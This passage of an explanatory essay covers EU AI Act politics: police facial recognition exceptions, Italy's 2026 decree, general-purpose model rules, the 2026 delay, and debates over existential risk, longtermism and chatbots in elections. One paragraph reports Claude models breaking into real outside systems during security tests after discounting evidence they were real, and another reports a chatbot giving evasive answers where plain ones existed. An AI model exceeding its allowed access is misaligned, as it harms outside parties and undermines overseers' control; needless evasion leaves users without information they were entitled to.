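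### What the AI Act bans and permits

Chiusi and the campaigners wanted a ban on biometric mass surveillance, but the closed negotiations on the AI Act produced a ban with exceptions. Since February 2025, police in the EU may not use live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except in three situations:

- to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
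- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in certain serious crimes, which the Act lists.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The list of crimes does not include racist chanting or breaking a stadium ban, so the live system Spadafora wanted in 2020 would now be illegal. The Act also requires the European Commission to publish yearly figures on live police use, which should reduce the secrecy a little.

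The Act permits identification after the event but classes it as high-risk. Police who search recordings for a particular suspect need authorisation within 48 hours at the latest, although the first identification of a suspect is exempt. They may not search indiscriminately without any link to a crime. But these safeguards are delayed because the Digital Omnibus, an EU law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, according to the critical essay *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* by Padella (2026).

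The ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, so a football club that scans faces for its own purposes is subject instead to data protection law, which can be strict. Privacy International reports that Spain's regulator fined the club Osasuna €200,000 over face recognition, partly because QR codes could do the same job with less intrusion.

Border control areas are another gap, since the Act's preamble does not treat them as publicly accessible spaces. Chiusi worked on migration technology in AlgorithmWatch's "Automation on the Move" project. He argues that AI will not "solve" migration and will entrench discrimination. This objection is broader than his case against stadium cameras because it applies to the technology's purpose as well as its accuracy.

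SARI offers some support for the point about discrimination. The database behind its Enterprise function covers people photographed after committing crimes, but Carrer notes that it also includes asylum seekers and anyone who renews a residence permit. A foreigner who has only renewed a permit can therefore appear among the possible matches for a crime, unlike an Italian whom the police have never photographed. The state has good reason to check the identity of people applying for papers, and Statewatch's *Italy* reports that SARI Enterprise had approval for verifying photographs in migrants' documents. But the state could check identities without using the same pictures in criminal investigations.

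### Italy's moratorium and the 2026 decree

In April 2021 the Italian deputy Filippo Sensi proposed a moratorium on facial recognition in public places. In a reaction published by Reclaim Your Face, the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, welcomed the attempt but thought the period was too short. Parliament adopted a moratorium that December and has since extended it, most recently to 31 December 2027.

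The moratorium is only partial. It stops the owner of a cinema or supermarket from installing such cameras (Hermes Center, 2026), but the police may use them with the Garante's approval, and courts and prosecutors may use them without it. The Olimpico system kept running for more than three years after the moratorium began.

On 4 August 2026 the government approved a decree on police use of AI. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that it appeared in the Official Gazette on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160 and has been in force since 30 September. It gives Italian police the national law they needed to use the AI Act's exceptions for live identification. Under the text approved in August, a public prosecutor can authorise preventive use for up to 15 days, with a possible extension of 15 more,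 according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. The police must delete data from unauthorised use unless they obtained it lawfully "on another legal basis". The Garante had asked the government to define that exception, but the August text did not.

The rules for stadiums and similar events were more controversial. The first draft would have let the police turn the faces of everyone present into templates and keep them for seven days. In July the Garante said that this did not comply with the AI Act, and Paolucci (2026), a constitutional lawyer, also critically examined the provision in *Osservazioni sullo schema di decreto legislativo*, written for a parliamentary hearing. The government then changed it. According to Studio Cataldi's *IA*, under the final decree police may link pictures of spectators' faces to their ticket details, use facial recognition only after a crime, and keep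 the data for seven days before it is automatically deleted.

This is close to what the police were doing at the Olimpico without an adequate legal basis. The best argument for the decree is that it is also close to the system the Garante approved there in 2016, which let police compare footage of clashes with photographs from the gates. An innocent spectator's picture should disappear within a week without becoming a template, and a victim of violence has a better chance of seeing the attacker identified. The Garante's current president, Pasquale Stanzione, also accepts that facial recognition has "significant investigative value" when its use is limited.

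The decree removes much of the legal objection that Soro raised in 2020, but the police can still collect a named photograph of every spectator in case one of them commits a crime. Francesco Paolo Micozzi, a lawyer whom Rijtano interviewed, warns that the same logic could be applied to religious gatherings or union meetings, and that people may stay away if they think they are being watched. The Olimpico system was still off in September 2026. But according to Blitz Quotidiano, new Interior Ministry rules for stadiums, issued ahead of the 2032 European Championship, require every turnstile to have cameras that can film each spectator's face.

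## The making of the AI Act and the argument over existential risk

The police exceptions for live facial recognition were among the last points that negotiators settled in the AI Act's trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the European Parliament, the Council (the governments of the member states) and the Commission agree on the text of an EU law. The final round began on 6 December 2023. Baccini (2023) reported in *Trilogue on EU act on artificial intelligence still stalled* that after 22 hours the negotiators had agreed in principle on the models behind chatbots, but not on which police uses to ban. They reached a deal late on 8 December, after more than 36 hours of talks in all.

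The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which took part in the campaign over the Act, complains in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* that after more than two years of public advocacy, most of the compromises were made in the final negotiations, which outsiders could not follow. Closed negotiations make it easier for governments to trade concessions, but they leave outsiders no chance to object to a clause before it is settled. Chiusi likewise complains that authorities introduce automated systems without giving people a chance to object first.

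AlgorithmWatch spoke on the negotiations as an organisation, often through Angela Müller, its head of policy. Chiusi himself contributed his work on borders and a 2023 book on Elon Musk.

### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, so software that ranks job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme, because the same model can do both jobs. In June 2023 the Parliament therefore proposed common rules for such general-purpose or "foundation" models. France, Germany and Italy resisted, and in November the talks broke down.

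Spain, which then chaired the Council, suggested strict duties only for "high-impact" models, those trained on large amounts of data with capabilities well above average. AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023) argues that size is a poor guide to danger, because careful training can make a large model safer and a malicious user can do a lot of harm with an average one. The op-ed also objects that suppliers could avoid responsibility by forbidding misuse in their terms of use. AlgorithmWatch said Spain's text diverted attention from models' existing effects on privacy, equality, data workers and the environment by postponing some monitoring until models became more powerful.

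Campaigners disagreed about whom to blame for the deadlock. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* attributes it to intense lobbying by American companies, and notes that the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had all travelled to Europe to meet policymakers. AlgorithmWatch presumed that the three governments wanted to protect European companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. The visits show that the American companies had access, and Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. The lobbying is well documented, but France and Germany had their own reasons to resist, so it is uncertain how much of the outcome the lobbying explains.

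The final Act sets two levels of duties for makers of general-purpose models. All must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, and most must also document how the model works. If a model poses "systemic risk", its maker must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

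A common way to estimate the calculations needed to train a model is to multiply its parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which exceeds the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and stays below the threshold, even if millions of voters ask it for advice. The Commission can still put the smaller model in the stricter group, using criteria that include its number of users, and this partly answers AlgorithmWatch's objection.

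AlgorithmWatch welcomed parts of the December deal but criticised the exceptions for national security, policing and migration. It also objected to letting developers help decide whether their own systems count as high-risk. ECNL went further and said developers could exempt themselves from every safeguard, which is too strong for the text adopted in 2024. Under that text, a developer who claims the exemption must record the reasons and register the system, and cannot claim it for systems that profile people. But the developer still makes the first judgement, and an authority has to notice if it is wrong.

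The Act does not cover systems built solely for research, including border technology. Its duties begin only when someone sells such a system or puts it to use. In *ADM and People on the Move*, Chiusi objects that the EU uses research programmes such as Horizon Europe to spend taxpayers' money on drones, satellites and algorithms for "digital border walls", although 29,000 people had died in the Mediterranean in ten years. According to Basic Thinking's *Grenzkontrollen mit KI* (2024), AlgorithmWatch wants clear rules on oversight and transparency for high-risk border systems, a say for the people affected, and a strict separation of military from civilian projects.

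### The 2026 delay

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them through the Digital Omnibus, which was meant to simplify EU digital law. A first attempt to reach a deal failed in spring 2026 over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The negotiators agreed in May, and the delay to December 2027 became law six days before the old deadline.

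Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the Council, said the deal would help companies by "reducing recurring administrative costs". L'Indipendente's *L'AI Act ancora non c'è ma Bruxelles ha già allentato le norme* (2026) describes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, as taking up the demands of industrial lobbies. Supporters also pointed out that the technical standards companies need to comply were late. But the delay means that people assessed by these systems for jobs, benefits or asylum must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

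The Omnibus also added a ban on AI tools that produce sexual deepfakes, as Startmag's *Is Brussels giving in to pressure from the US and Big Tech* notes. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, had caused an outcry by using it to make sexualised images of real women and children.

### Chiusi on Musk and longtermism

Chiusi's *L'uomo che vuole risolvere il futuro* ("The man who wants to solve the future") appeared early in 2023, before the final fight over the Act. It treats Musk as the representative of an ideology. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future and the people who may live in it is a key moral priority. Many longtermists come from effective altruism, a movement that Chiusi describes as trying to do the most good per unit of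 money donated.

In a passage Paura quotes from the book, Chiusi notes that Musk, otherwise a libertarian, calls for rules on AI. Yet Musk was absent from the debate on the European law and ignored civil society's campaigns against algorithmic discrimination and biometric surveillance. He focused mainly on vague moral declarations "steeped in longtermism", such as the Asilomar principles, which Chiusi says Musk helped to write.

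The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published those 23 principles after a conference in 2017. They are vague about enforcement and don't specify who would check compliance or punish a breach. But only five fall under "longer-term issues". Under one of the others, any AI system involved in a court's decisions should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit, which is close to what Chiusi wants from public bodies.

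Musk himself stayed out of the European debate, but he had given millions to the Future of Life Institute, which from 2021 urged EU lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems in the AI Act.

Musk's later conduct fits Chiusi's description fairly well. In 2024 he went beyond declarations and backed a Californian bill that would have required safety plans from the makers of the largest models, but the bill was about catastrophes. In July 2025 his company xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. The Grok scandal then involved the kind of present harm that Chiusi had accused Musk of neglecting.

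The book is less convincing when it links longtermism to Musk's alarm about falling birth rates. Chiusi argues that if each human being is a store of value for humanity, an embryo has a "potential" that deserves protection, and that this leads easily to opposing abortion. But someone can want a large future population and still think that the state should not decide who gives birth. Paura also points out that an ageing and shrinking population would be a real problem regardless of longtermism.

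### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Musk could be inconsistent or self-interested and still be right that advanced AI is dangerous. Chiusi's complaint about him hints at a broader argument, that attention to extinction takes time, money and political will away from people whom AI is already harming. His colleagues Müller and Spielkamp make this argument most fully in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper.

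They mainly criticise a calculation that compares saving lives now with reducing the risk of extinction. Suppose one programme will certainly save 10,000 lives, and another will reduce the probability of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the second saves 8,000 lives on average, so the first is better. If a trillion future people are counted too, the second saves more than a million. But if it reduces the probability by only one in a billion, the figure falls to about 1,000 and the first is better again, so the ranking depends on the size of the reduction, which nobody can measure.

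Müller and Spielkamp call this "false precision", because surveys of AI experts collect personal judgements about something that has never happened, whereas the odds of a coin toss can be based on observed frequencies. They also argue that the calculation leaves no room for rights, because trillions of possible lives outweigh any violation of a living person's dignity. It may undervalue slower dangers too, such as human rights abuses that weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe. They admit that showing such a bias would need more research.

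The longtermists Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that the probabilities at stake are too high for a reasonable person to ignore. Longtermists also reply that someone who refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it, and that even spending nothing assumes something about its size.

Concern about extinction does not depend on valuing future generations. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at one in ten, compared with one in 1,000 for climate change. Even a risk a tenth as large as his AI estimate would be reason to worry about people alive today. Rejecting longtermism does not refute the estimate, though it is only Ord's judgement.

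Paura shares Chiusi's dislike of Musk's politics but fears that critics will treat all long-term thinking as the creed of a sect. In 2013 an Oxford commission that included the economist Amartya Sen and the former Chilean president Michelle Bachelet called for institutions that take future generations into account, and nobody would call its members Muskian extremists. People also dismissed early warnings about pandemics and the environment as alarmism. If critics dwell only on the present, Paura argues, they leave the future to Musk. He sees nothing wrong with preparing for dangerous AI as long as it does not draw effort away from present problems.

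In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. In three preregistered survey experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were in any case much more concerned about the immediate harms.

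This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about repeated exposure over years, and has very little bearing on money or lawmakers' time, which are limited. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), donors concerned about existential risk spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions, and created a supply of staff for AI labs, think tanks and the American government. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million from one funder, Open Philanthropy, for AI safety research. They do not show that any of this money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, which they would need to do to show crowding out.

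The AI Act is a useful test because lawmakers had to deal with both kinds of risk in one text. Its preamble lists loss of control over models and harmful bias among the systemic risks. Concern about extinction did not displace the dispute over police surveillance, which took up more of the negotiators' time than general-purpose models did. In 2026 they postponed the duties that protect people from discrimination, while the duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The governments' stated reason for the delay was the cost to business, although it looks like crowding out. Competitiveness has been a bigger obstacle than concern about extinction to the rules that Chiusi and AlgorithmWatch want.

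Chiusi's former co-editor Nicolas Kayser-Bril suspects that industry benefits from the doomsday debate anyway. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, and argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future dangers. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the same suspicion and notes that executives rarely say their own product might end the world. The worry also predates OpenAI by at least 13 years, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about existential risks in 2002. Companies may still exploit a fear they did not invent, and OpenAI opposed the Californian bill that Musk supported.

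Events in 2026 have made it harder to call loss of control speculative. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. They acted recklessly but were not trying to escape, and in October the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low as of July. But METR's main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, which offers little reassurance while capabilities are growing quickly. Extinction is still a forecast, but AI agents already exceed their limits and harm outsiders, so they also belong on a list of present harms.

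### Chatbots and elections

AlgorithmWatch would like regulators to focus first on harms such as chatbots giving voters false answers. In 2023 it worked with AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, to test Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot with web search. From late August to early October, the researchers asked it about the coming elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. They asked in German, French and English about candidates, polls and how to vote, and checked the answers.

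About a third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated candidates and invented scandals. The error rate was 37% in German, 24% in French and 20% in English. The chatbot gave evasive answers in about 40% of cases, even when a plain answer was available. The researchers reported problems to Microsoft, but a new sample a month later showed little improvement. Chiusi's staff profile at AlgorithmWatch, which lists his main projects, does not mention the study, so the findings should be credited to the two organisations.

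The study shows that Microsoft had released an unreliable source of election information. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the study does not show how many voters used the product or believed its answers. The error rate was also measured on a 2023 product, and models have improved greatly since then.

Newer tests have found bias that voters can't easily notice, unlike a wrong election date, which they can check. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of imaginary voters and asked which party suited each voter. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first, often when the voter's views matched another party's.

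Chatbots can also persuade voters. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The version supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around ten points. But these participants had agreed to talk about politics, and a campaign would first have to persuade people to start the conversation.

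Sceptics think the danger to elections is exaggerated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce before generative AI, and had limited effect because few people wanted them. If so, more supply would change little. This argument works better for fake news articles than for chatbots, since a voter who asks a chatbot when the polls close may get a false answer without seeking one.

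The best evidence on the sceptics' side comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up largely because of worries about extreme risks. Its researchers found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, they also found that using a chatbot raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones about as much as searching the internet did.
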